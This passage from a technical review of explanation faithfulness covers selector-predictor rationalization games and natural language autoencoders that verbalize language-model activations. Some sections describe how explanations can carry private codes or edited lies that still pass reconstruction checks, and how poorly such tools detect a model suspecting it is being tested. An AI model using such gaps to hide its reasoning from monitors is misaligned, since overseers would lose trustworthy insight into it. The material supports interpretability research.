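*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes how the two networks could exploit this. The selector classifies each text itself, then picks a comma for one class and a full stop for the other. For example, it picks the comma from the negative review "Dull film, badly acted." and the full stop from the positive review "Great film, well acted." The predictor learns that a comma means "negative" and a full stop means "positive", so it is right whenever the selector is.

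This code gives accurate predictions from a single token, so the training objective has no reason to prefer "dull" and "great". The rationale is even faithful in a narrow sense, because the predictor really did rely on the comma. But the selector did the actual classifying, and the comma tells us nothing about how. (Models that explain activations in generated text could develop private codes as well.)

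In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) looked for codes in practice. They trained Lei and colleagues' model on the parts of beer reviews that describe appearance, and it tended to select colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". They suspect that the networks had divided the colours into a positive and a negative group. The model's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the full text.

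This suggests a colour code, but colours might also have a real connection with the ratings. A colour code would work less well than a punctuation code because the selector can only pick colours that the review mentions, which could explain the lower accuracy. Lei and colleagues' precision measure wouldn't detect such a code either, since colour words usually come from sentences about appearance.

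### An opponent that reads the leftovers

If the selector picks only a comma, all the words that indicate the label remain in the unselected text. Yu and colleagues therefore add an opponent that tries to predict the label from the unselected text.

1. The selector divides the text into the rationale and the leftovers.
2. The predictor learns to predict the label from the rationale. Its loss, L_p, is the average of −ln(the probability it gave the correct label).
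3. The opponent learns to predict the label from the leftovers, with a loss L_c calculated in the same way.
4. The selector learns to minimise L_p + λ_g × max(0, L_p − L_c + h), plus penalties for long or scattered rationales.

The number h is the margin by which the opponent should do worse than the predictor. Suppose h is 0.5. Under the punctuation code, both networks classify well, with L_p and L_c at 0.05, say, so the max term is 0.5. If the selector picks the telling words instead, the opponent has to guess between two classes and L_c rises to about 0.69. The term is then max(0, 0.05 − 0.69 + 0.5) = 0. (For stability, Yu and colleagues used the two networks' accuracies in place of L_p and L_c when training the selector.)

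They prove that a rationale is optimal for the selector if it is short, predicts the label as well as the full text does, and leaves too little information in the remaining text to predict the label well. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a rationale, and it doesn't rule out a code between the selector and the predictor. If the selector picks "dull" together with a comma, the remaining text is uninformative, but the predictor could still rely on the comma. Training against the opponent encourages the selector to include the informative words, but it can't make the predictor use them.

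Yu and colleagues also tried a label-aware selector, which receives the label that a separate classifier predicts from the full text. This makes it easier for codes to develop, because the selector only has to pass the label on. The table gives their results for beer appearance. Precision and recall compare the rationales with the sentences people had marked. The first two columns are for rationales with 10% of the words, and the third is for 20%. For the last two columns, the texts contained only the comments on appearance.

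| Selector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Accuracy, appearance comments only | Accuracy from the leftovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 65.7% | 17.8% | 19.8% | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Lei and colleagues | 82.1% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| The same, with opponent | 83.5% | 86.5% | 85.2% | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Label-aware | 87.1% | 68.4% | 59.6% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Label-aware, with opponent | 86.2% | 85.7% | 79.4% | 85.3% | 73.6% |

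Without an opponent, the label-aware selector reached 87.1% accuracy on whole reviews, nearly matching the 87.6% of a classifier given the full text. But its precision was almost 18 points lower than that of Lei and colleagues' selector. On the appearance comments, the text it left out was more informative than the text left out by a random selection. Adding the opponent lowered accuracy by about one point and restored most of the precision.

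Adding the opponent improved Lei and colleagues' selector much less. Recall rose by about five points, but precision and the accuracy of predictions from the unselected words hardly changed. This makes sense if the selector was already choosing mostly informative words.

Even with the opponent, the leftover text gave about 73% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. One reason may be the limit of about eight words per rationale, since a review can contain more clues than that. Another may be that the pattern of blanks itself reveals the label, because the method replaces selected words with blanks instead of closing the gaps.

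Two people also tried to guess the sentiment from the leftovers. They were right 58.0% of the time for the label-aware selector with the opponent, and 63.5% for Lei and colleagues' selector. They judged the leftovers insufficient in 54.0% of cases for the first selector and 43.5% for the second. Both results favour the new method, but it differs from the old one in two ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the opponent.

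### Rationales for both verdicts

Chang and colleagues use an opponent to produce alternative explanations on purpose. Their method gives each review one rationale for a positive verdict and another for a negative one. Three networks produce the positive rationales:

1. One selector reads positive reviews and picks words that should look as if they came from a positive review.
2. A second selector reads negative reviews and tries to do the same.
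3. A discriminator sees only the selected words and estimates the probability d that they came from a positive review.

The discriminator minimises

−P(positive) × (the average of ln d for the first selector) − P(negative) × (the average of ln(1 − d) for the second selector).

Both selectors are trained to maximize d while keeping their selections short and continuous. The second selector is therefore the opponent of the other two networks. The method does the same for negative rationales with the classes swapped.

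A punctuation code gives the first selector no advantage here, because the second can copy it. If 90% of reviews in each class contain a comma, the second selector can pick commas as often as the first, and the discriminator can do no better than chance. The first selector does gain an advantage from "delicious" if the word occurs in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones, because the second selector can pick it in at most 5% of negative reviews. If there are equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and both selectors pick the word whenever they can, the probability that a selected "delicious" came from a positive review is 0.30/0.35, or about 86%.

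Chang and colleagues prove that if words occur and are selected independently of one another, the best strategy is to select words that are more common in the class in question. They conclude that their method will not suffer from codes. The proof doesn't fully support this conclusion, because words in real reviews aren't independent and training may not reach the best strategy.

The researchers compared their method with Lei and colleagues' method and with one that trains a separate selector for each class to raise that class's score in a fixed classifier. The table shows F1 scores, in percent, for agreement with marked passages. People marked the passages in the beer reviews, and for the Amazon reviews the researchers automatically took the text after "pros:" and "cons:".

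| Reviews | Lei and colleagues' method | Fixed classifier | Class-wise method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, books | 29.5 | 39.8 | 43.6 |
| Amazon, electronics | 31.3 | 38.8 | 46.4 |
| Beer, appearance | 56.2 | 50.4 | 59.9 |
| Beer, aroma | 57.3 | 39.8 | 40.1 |
| Beer, palate | 47.5 | 29.4 | 50.9 |

These scores are for rationales that support the true label. Chang and colleagues suggest that aroma is the exception because the marked passages often mix praise and criticism, and a rationale for one label covers only part of such a passage.

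For the opposite label, only the Amazon reviews have marked passages. The class-wise method had slightly higher precision than the fixed-classifier method, but a lower F1. On book reviews, for example, it had lower recall because it selected 15.2% of the text, compared with 27.9% for the fixed-classifier method.

Chang and colleagues also showed people the selected words and asked them to guess the sentiment. For beer appearance, 85% of guesses matched the true label when people saw the supporting rationale. When they saw the opposing rationale, which was meant to mislead them about the same beer, 68% of guesses were wrong.

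In one example, the reviewer liked the beer's appearance. The supporting rationale mentions a "frothy light brown head with excellent retention", while the opposing one is "really light body like water". But the second phrase describes how the beer feels in the mouth, so it isn't evidence against the appearance. When people had to identify both the aspect and the sentiment, they gave the intended answer for only 41% of the opposing rationales for appearance.

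The selector can also mislead by leaving words out. The instructions for participants included a warning that "This is not bad" might appear with "not" hidden. The discriminator receives only the selected words, so it can't detect that "not" is missing.

These two rationales support different verdicts, whereas the heatmaps for "waste" and "was" are rival explanations of the same output. A review can contain good evidence for both verdicts, so finding a negative rationale doesn't discredit the positive one. The rationales also don't show how a classifier weighed the evidence, because the method has no predictor that takes both as input and outputs a verdict. To explain another model's decision, Chang and colleagues suggest using that model's prediction in place of the true label.

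### Codes that arise by accident

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that the selector can create a misleading correlation even if the dataset contains none. Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and each contains a full stop, so full stops don't help predict the label. If an untrained selector happens to pick the full stop from 60 positive and 40 negative reviews, then 60% of the full stops that reach the predictor come from positive reviews. The predictor starts to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review, which rewards the selector for picking it from positive reviews more often.

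To test the idea, Liu and colleagues trained a selector only to keep its selections short and continuous, so it picked an essentially random 10% of each review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on beer aroma. A classifier trained on full reviews was right only about 58% of the time on the same fragments. They conclude that the fragments contained little real sentiment and that the predictor had learned trivial patterns.

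But the 95% is accuracy on the training data, and it didn't carry over to new reviews. The predictor may have memorised many of the fragments. The selector in this experiment also never received feedback about the labels, so it had no way to develop a code. The 58% may understate how informative the fragments were, because the classifier that scored it had learned from full reviews. In Yu and colleagues' experiment on beer appearance, a classifier trained on a random 10% of the words reached 65.7%. Liu and colleagues' test shows that a predictor can do very well in training without meaningful words, but it's weak evidence that selectors create false correlations.

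Their remedy provides a more relevant test. They add an attacker, another selector that looks for words in a review that will make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker can pick the full stop from a negative review. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The attacker learns to minimise the predictor's loss for the wrong label.
2. The selector and predictor train as usual, but the predictor also learns to give each class a probability of 0.5 when it sees the attacker's words.

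A review can contain real evidence for the wrong label, and the second step might teach the predictor to ignore that evidence everywhere. Liu and colleagues show that it won't ignore it completely. Suppose the selector picks a positive word from a share P₁ of the positive reviews, and the attacker picks the same word from a share P₂ of the negative ones. With equally many reviews in each class, the predictor settles on a positive probability of

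(P₁ + 0.5 × P₂) / (P₁ + P₂).

This is at least 0.75 whenever P₁ ≥ P₂. For a word with P₁ = 0.9 and P₂ = 0.1, it is 0.95.

The same formula shows that a code could survive. If the selector picks a full stop from every positive review and the attacker picks one from every negative review, the probability is 0.75, so the predictor still classifies full stops as positive. However, the loss for a correct label is higher with the code (−ln 0.75 = 0.29) than with the real positive word (−ln 0.95 = 0.05), so the remedy discourages codes but doesn't rule them out.

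If a code like this had remained after training, the attacker could have flipped almost every prediction. In the experiments on beer reviews, the attacker succeeded only about half the time against predictors trained with the remedy, and much more often against those trained without it. This is fairly good evidence that the remedy works, although some of the attacker's successes against predictors trained without it may have come from real criticism or praise of another aspect of the beer.

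The rationales also agreed better with the words people had marked. The table shows F1 scores, in percent, for rationales containing about 10% of the text. FR, a more recent method, discourages codes by making the selector and predictor share an encoder.

| Reviews | Lei and colleagues' method | With attacker | FR | With attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
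| Beer, aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| Beer, palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| Hotel, location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| Hotel, service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 |

Liu and colleagues also tested longer rationales on the beer reviews, and the attacker raised F1 in all twelve comparisons. They used a single random seed for all the text experiments, so the size of each gain is uncertain, but luck is unlikely to explain gains in all 24 comparisons. A bigger limitation is that almost all the marked beer reviews are positive (923 of 936 for appearance), so these scores are very weak evidence about rationales for negative reviews.

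The marked hotel reviews are more balanced, and there the attacker made the biggest difference on service. Rationale F1 rose from 33.5 to 47.1 while prediction accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0%, so comparing the two models by accuracy alone would slightly favor the one with the worse rationales.

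## Text explanations trained to reconstruct a model's activations

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes new English text intended to describe what is in a language model's activation, its internal state at one point in the input, whereas a rationale can contain only words from the input. One model turns the activation into an explanation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone, much as a selector and a predictor cooperate. The explanation now has to preserve an activation instead of a prediction, so the question becomes whether very different texts can rebuild the same activation equally well.

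Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for three Claude models and released others for open models, whose parameters anyone can download.

### From an activation to a text and back

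An NLA handles one activation at a time.

1. The model under study, the target model, reads a text. The researchers take its activation h at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers, and scale it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer, a copy of the target model, gets a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. At one position in the prompt, the activation stands in for a word's embedding. The verbalizer then writes an explanation of a few short paragraphs.
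3. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads the explanation but not the original text, and produces a guess ĥ.
4. The squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² measures how far off the guess is.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word, so training begins with a supervised stage. Claude Opus 4.5 reads many snippets of text and guesses which features a language model would be using at the end of each one to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these guesses from the corresponding activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the guesses. The first explanations therefore imitate what Claude Opus 4.5 inferred from the text alone.

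Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer's explanations based on −‖h − ĥ‖², so that explanations that lead to better reconstructions become more likely. The reconstructor keeps training at the same time, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after supervised training.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (the average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (the average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

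where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄, and the guesses miss by 0.125, the FVE is 1 − 0.125/0.5 = 0.75. In the Claude NLAs, the supervised start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

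The reward doesn't require an explanation to be true or readable. In some early runs without the supervised start, the text became garbled while the FVE went up. The two models could also develop a private code, like the selector that picks commas for one class and full stops for the other. To check for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor wasn't relying on exact wording. But a code made of false facts could survive this test, because an invented name is still there after translation.

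### More informative, still mostly unsupported

To check whether training improves the explanations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tasks in which they knew what information the activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat while the writing got worse. The researchers had some reason to expect fewer false claims, since deleting a true claim from an explanation hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. When the text was about Korean historical records, for example, an explanation named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred in the explanations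 of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured informativeness and confabulation separately, using the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for both. To measure informativeness, the model read only the explanation and answered questions about the original text, such as its topic, tense or language. To measure confabulation, it read both the explanation and the original text, split the explanation into individual claims and marked each as supported, contradicted or unsupported. The table shows the results for four NLAs that Anthropic released.

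| Target model | Classification questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the explanation taken up by such claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

An explanation can do well in the first column and badly in the second because false details can still carry true information. For example, a reader can infer from an invented sentence in the past tense that the original is in the past tense.

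The explanations also contain more than the general topic. Lek and colleagues paired similar texts and wrote, for each pair, a question whose answer differs between the two texts. Without an explanation, the reader could only guess. Late in the training of their own NLAs, the right explanation raised the reader's typical probability for the correct answer from 50% to between 68% and 82%, depending on the model (converted here from average log-probabilities). The explanation of the other text had a larger effect, lowering the probability to between 8% and 20%.

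They trained these NLAs with the original method on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and a third open model, Apertus-v1.5-8B. To follow the changes, they used an index,

½ × (R/R₀ + D/D₀),

where R is the share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted, D is the number of writing defects per explanation, and R₀ and D₀ are the values after the supervised start. The index rose along with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

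Most of that rise must come from the writing. By late in training, the number of defects per explanation had grown by 0.71 to 1.00, to around 1.5, an increase of at least three-quarters. The share of unsupported claims had grown by at most 11 percentage points, to around 80%, an increase of less than a fifth. Also, any two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated, whether or not one causes the other. The index is good evidence that better reconstruction doesn't bring more accurate explanations, but weaker evidence that it causes false claims. The flat rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found, with other models and another judge, is fairly close to these results.

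### Unsupported by the text, or untrue of the model

All of these percentages depend on a language model's judgement, which Lek and colleagues list as a limitation of their study. The judge that decided whether claims were supported could be consistently too strict or too lenient. It also left out claims about the target model's hidden computation and predictions about upcoming text, so the 76% to 93% covers only claims that someone could check against the source.

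A claim in an explanation can also be faithful to the model without being supported by the source text. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had concluded that the user was a Russian speaker. A judge comparing these explanations with the prompt would probably mark that claim as unsupported. But the claim may well have been accurate about the model, since the model did go on to answer in Russian, and the researchers later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

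The judge can also mark a detail as supported when the activation doesn't contain it. The verbalizer is itself a language model, so it can guess a likely detail, and the judge will accept the guess if it is true of the text.

### Why the reward permits false claims

In one text from Lek and colleagues' study, Jonn Hart is the stage name of a performer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's explanation gives his real full name as "Kristopher Ellis" and includes two other wrong names. These wrong names may still help the reconstructor. If the activation mainly represents that the text is giving someone's real name, any name in the explanation conveys that. The reconstructor learns from the verbalizer's explanations, so it can learn to treat an invented name as a sign that some name occurs there. The reward then favours including a false name over leaving the name out.

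Lek and colleagues also found a gap in what the reward can register at all. Suppose that activations point in only four directions, right, left, up and down, and that all four are equally common. The reconstructor has to commit to a single guess of length 1. Its lowest possible expected error is

2 − 2‖μ‖,

where μ is the average of the activations that the explanation leaves open. Without an explanation, the four directions cancel out, so μ is zero and the error is 2. The explanation "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, but right and left also cancel out and the error is still 2. An explanation that leaves right and up open rules out just as many, but now μ has a length of 0.71 and the error falls to 0.59. The reward therefore depends on how an explanation shifts the average, and a verbalizer can earn nothing for some true and useful information.

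Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation,

x = a × h + b × noise, with a² + b² = 1,

and asks it to remove the noise with the explanation's help. Say the true direction is right, but the noise makes it look about halfway between right and up. "Horizontal" now rules out up, so the reconstructor does better with the explanation than without it. The verbalizer's reward is based on the error summed over many noise levels, from almost clean to almost pure noise. In the four-direction example, "horizontal" earns about 0.69 more than an explanation with no information.

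The table compares the original method with Flow-NLA for the three retrained models. The original method comes first in each cell.

| Target model | Classification questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7%, 80.3% | 83.7%, 71.9% | 1.63, 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2%, 83.8% | 77.8%, 60.8% | 1.38, 0.89 |
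| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 77.5%, 78.4% | 81.3%, 72.8% | 1.50, 0.75 |

Flow-NLA's explanations are about as informative and clearly less confabulated, although well over half of their claims still lack support. It's less clear why they improved. The new reward doesn't check claims against the text either, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still favour unsupported wording. They also changed other parts of training, such as the reconstructor's supervised start and the way it scores explanations, so the new reward may not account for all of the improvement.

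### Starting from false explanations

Lek and colleagues cite the closest counterpart to Wiegreffe and Pinter's attention adversary. In this experiment, researchers used Anthropic's released code to train several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the text Claude wrote for the initial supervised training. They wanted to know how much of the final explanations comes from the activations and how much from Claude's guesses.

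In the first variant, every starting explanation ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps. In the second, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions, a change that should be harder to remove. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of the explanations mentioned Carthage. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, so words that didn't help reconstruction left less room for other words.

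The third variant started from false statements related to each text, which the experimenters asked Claude to write. For an announcement of a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. After training, another Claude model rated the claims in explanations of 1,000 new texts from 0 (false) to 1 (true), skipping any it couldn't check. The experimenters call the result plausibility, but it measures agreement with the text, not how convincing people find an explanation.

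| Starting explanations | FVE after supervised start | FVE at the end | Claims true of the text after supervised start | Claims true of the text at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, so their FVE gave little sign that one made about eleven times as many true claims as the other. Reinforcement learning made the ordinary NLA's claims less accurate than they had been after the initial supervised training. Its final accuracy of 7.6% is close to Lek and colleagues' result for the released Qwen NLA, where 7.4% of claims had support.

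An attention adversary has its own hidden states, so its different attention may accurately describe a different model. This experiment avoids that objection because the target model stayed frozen and both NLAs explained the same activations. But the reconstructors differed, since each had learned to reconstruct activations from its own verbalizer's texts. Giving each reconstructor the other verbalizer's explanations would show how much of the success depends on this pairing. The diagnostic network similarly tested whether attention weights were useful outside the model that produced them.

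The two sets of explanations may also be more alike than the last column suggests. Even when it was supposed to lie, Claude almost always quoted the end of the text correctly. In one example, the text breaks off in the middle of "exercise", and both final NLAs correctly give the last token as "exer" while inventing most of the rest. An NLA that started from only the last paragraph of Claude's explanations, which describes the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. So perhaps both NLAs rebuilt the activation mainly from a few true words they shared, and the other paragraphs could vary. It's also possible that the false details varied with the text in a regular way, which the reconstructor could learn to decode.

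The result comes from a small, older model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used. There was no seed baseline like the one for attention, so we don't know how much the accuracy of claims varies between ordinary runs. Even the better of the two explanations compared was bad. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, and 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details were accurate, even though its FVE was only 0.61. Larger models might be less affected by false starting explanations, but nobody has tested that here.

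### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction is the wrong kind of test for an explanation, because the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from text that identifies it but doesn't explain what it does.

An explanation might have two parts, one saying that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and another saying that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to identify the activation, in which case deleting the second doesn't lower the reconstruction score. Replacing the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, affects the score only if the new words change the reconstructed vector. If they change it very little, the false explanation scores about as well as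 the true one.

This matters most for claims about what a model is thinking, which nobody can check against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Their measure was generally higher for tests than for ordinary use, and it moved in the expected direction when they steered the model's activations or made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation representing that a prompt looks artificial would behave the same way. The measure seems to track some difference between tests and ordinary use, but these checks can't establish that it tracks a belief about being tested.

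Šekrst and Geld's argument shows that good reconstruction isn't sufficient for a good description, but not that the descriptions are usually wrong or that reconstruction is unrelated to truth. Deleting true claims did hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld say this is because true statements about a text tend to point to vectors near the right one. That seems likely, but reconstruction would still be some evidence of truth, though weak, wherever a false claim points elsewhere.

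Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the distinction on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor turned each explanation into a vector, and the explanation whose vector was closest to the real activation won. The NLA's own explanation won all 320 comparisons with explanations of activations from other conversations. Against versions with a single claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it won only 60.2% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

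The first result shows that the explanations identify activations very well. The second is less certain because it rests on 35 cases and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 47% and 73%. The rivals also shared at least 96% of their words with the original, which would make them hard to tell apart even for a reconstructor that was somewhat sensitive to truth.

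A bigger problem is that Denamganaï had to assume that the NLA's own explanation was true. In Lek and colleagues' test of the released Qwen NLA, 92.6% of claims lacked support. If "trademark" was already made up, changing it to "copyright" only replaces one false claim with another, and there's no reason to expect a better reconstruction from the first. The test would be fairer if it used only claims that the conversation clearly supports. As it stands, it shows that an explanation can identify an activation almost perfectly while the reconstructor gives little guidance about any single claim.

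### Editing an explanation to change the output

If a description is right, changing what it describes should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the explanation at the line break already mentions a rabbit. They edited the explanation so that the rabbit became a mouse and the carrots became cheese. The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the researchers added a multiple of

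(vector from the edited explanation) − (vector from the original explanation)

to the model's activation. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time, ending the line with "mouse" or "house".

Since the edited text contains the word "mouse", the vector may only make that word more likely. Another of their experiments avoids this problem. The user asks for an odd number, but the system prompt says that even numbers are rewarded, and the model usually gives an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation and steered the model in the same way. It gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, although the edit contained nothing about odd numbers. However, small changes to the prompt changed the model's answers, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

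The largest test of this kind concerns self-checking. Models that reason step by step before answering often interrupt themselves with "Wait" or "Let me verify". In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) trained an NLA for Qwen3-1.7B and applied it at paragraph breaks in the model's solutions to maths problems. The last paragraph of each explanation predicts what comes next. Vitenko replaced this paragraph with a fixed sentence that predicted either a check ("Wait, let me double-check that.") or the next step of the solution. Vitenko then scaled the difference between the two reconstructions to a quarter of the activation's length and added it once at that break. The table shows how often the next paragraph began with doubt.

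| Added at the paragraph break | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a paragraph starting with "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit predicting the next step | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Each edit had an effect only where the behavior had room to change, and the effect was in the direction the edit's text describes. The random vector showed neither pattern, so the content of the edit clearly matters. The reconstructor had evidently learned to turn English text about doubt into a vector that affects doubting.

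That is strong evidence about the reconstructor but much weaker evidence about the verbalizer. Vitenko inserted the same sentences at every break, and they might have produced a similar vector even if the rest of the explanation had been wrong or no verbalizer had read the activation. Vitenko points out that the experiments didn't test generic texts without the NLA's explanations. Šekrst and Geld make a related point about the rabbit and the reward. In their view, the edited word leads the reconstructor to a different region of activations, and the steering shows what the activation does, not the reconstruction score.

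A comparison without editing gives better evidence about the verbalizer. Vitenko compared the words in explanations from just before different kinds of paragraph in 289 correct solutions. "Wait" appeared in 43.6% of explanations before a paragraph starting with "Wait", but in only 1.7% before a paragraph with no sign of doubt. The verbalizer had no access to the next paragraph, so it must have used something in the activation that predicts it. The details were still unreliable. One explanation correctly reported that the model had run into a contradiction, but quoted a sentence that wasn't in the solution.

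The NLA also reconstructed these activations poorly, with an FVE of 0.30 on reasoning compared with 0.63 on web and chat texts. The edits still worked on reasoning, so an explanation can be useful for steering even when it doesn't reconstruct the activation well.

Vitenko then averaged the next-step edits from 35 breaks in a single solution and added the resulting vector throughout other solutions, at full strength. On 1,319 school maths questions, this shortened the model's output by 45.8%, while accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points from 90.3%. But a vector made from the doubt edits did not produce more paragraphs of doubt. So the text of an edit predicts its effect at one point better than its effect over a whole solution.

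### Training the model so that its activations can be checked

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, July 2026) proposes changing the target model itself. The proposal starts from an audit of a released Qwen NLA. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time, and found that reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of them. That figure is a lower bound, because the test missed many cases in which the activation was known to contain the information.

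Dingeto then trained small NLAs on artificial stories and market scenes, where the true content of every activation is known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which reconstruction depended on a false statement. A substitute reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's texts mostly ignored the coded statements but still relied on the true ones. The released NLA had a different problem, because its activations apparently didn't contain most of the specific facts.

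The remedy, called RECAP, makes the target model keep chosen information in a form that is easy to read. During training, simple linear classifiers try to read this information from the model's activations, and the model learns to minimise

(its ordinary language-modelling loss) + w × (the classifiers' loss),

where w sets how much readability counts. Afterwards, anyone can train a new linear classifier, called a probe, and use it to check what an explanation says about the chosen information.

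On the artificial data, explanations from new NLAs for RECAP models were correct about the chosen facts almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. Dingeto also tested RECAP on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, with 64 chosen words. New probes detected whether a word was present with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.) The language-modelling loss rose by 0.010, which was within the range of chance. But a new verbalizer got the chosen content right only 44% to 46% of the time, so the probes improved much more than the explanations did.

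Probes were also more robust to deceptive edits than the reconstruction score. Dingeto edited explanations so that they contained lies but still scored well on reconstruction. The edits removed about 87% of the penalty the lies would otherwise have caused. A probe on the RECAP model still detected the lies with an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on an ordinary model did no better than chance. The probe reads the activation directly, so rewording an explanation can't change the probe's output.

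RECAP works only for information that someone has chosen in advance and can label. It is feasible to label the presence of a word but much harder to label a hidden plan or a suspicion of being tested. RECAP also produces a different model, so it can't explain the decisions of one already in use. And a probe can show that an activation contains a fact without showing that the model uses it. To find out whether the model does, someone would still have to change the activation and watch the output.

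## What an unchanged output does and does not prove

Most of the experiments so far produced a second explanation while some measure of the output stayed nearly the same. The table compares eight of them.

| Case | Altered | Held nearly fixed | Change in the explanation | Compared with | Did the alternative pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and Wallace, search | Attention weights, one text at a time | Text, parameters, hidden states, prediction (TVD up to 0.01) | JSD often close to 0.69 | Nothing | No test |
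| Wiegreffe and Pinter, IMDb | All parameters | Predictions (TVD 0.022) | JSD 0.615 | Base weights, as a guide for a word-by-word classifier | No, F1 0.700 against 0.905 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter, Anaemia | All parameters | F1 (0.938 for both models) | JSD 0.576 | The same | Yes, F1 0.932 against 0.931 |
| Amini and Kosseim, LSTM, one informative word | All parameters | Predictions (TVD 0.015) | JSD 0.693 | The informative word | At most one of the two can |
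| Pruthi and colleagues, surgeons | All parameters | Accuracy (96.4%) | Attention on gender words from 50.3% to 0.08% | Original attention, shown to three readers | Yes with the readers, who gave it 2.67 out of 4 against 3.00 |
| Dombrowski and colleagues, photos | Pixels | Model, predicted class | Heatmap resembles another photo's | The other photo's heatmap | No test of faithfulness |
| Liu and colleagues, hotel service | Training game | Accuracy (97.5% and 97.0%) | Not measured directly | Words that people had marked | Yes, F1 47.1 against 33.5 |
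| NLAs with false starting texts | Starting explanations | Target model, activations, reconstruction (FVE 0.70 and 0.68) | True claims from 7.6% to 0.7% | Source text | No, and the original did badly too |

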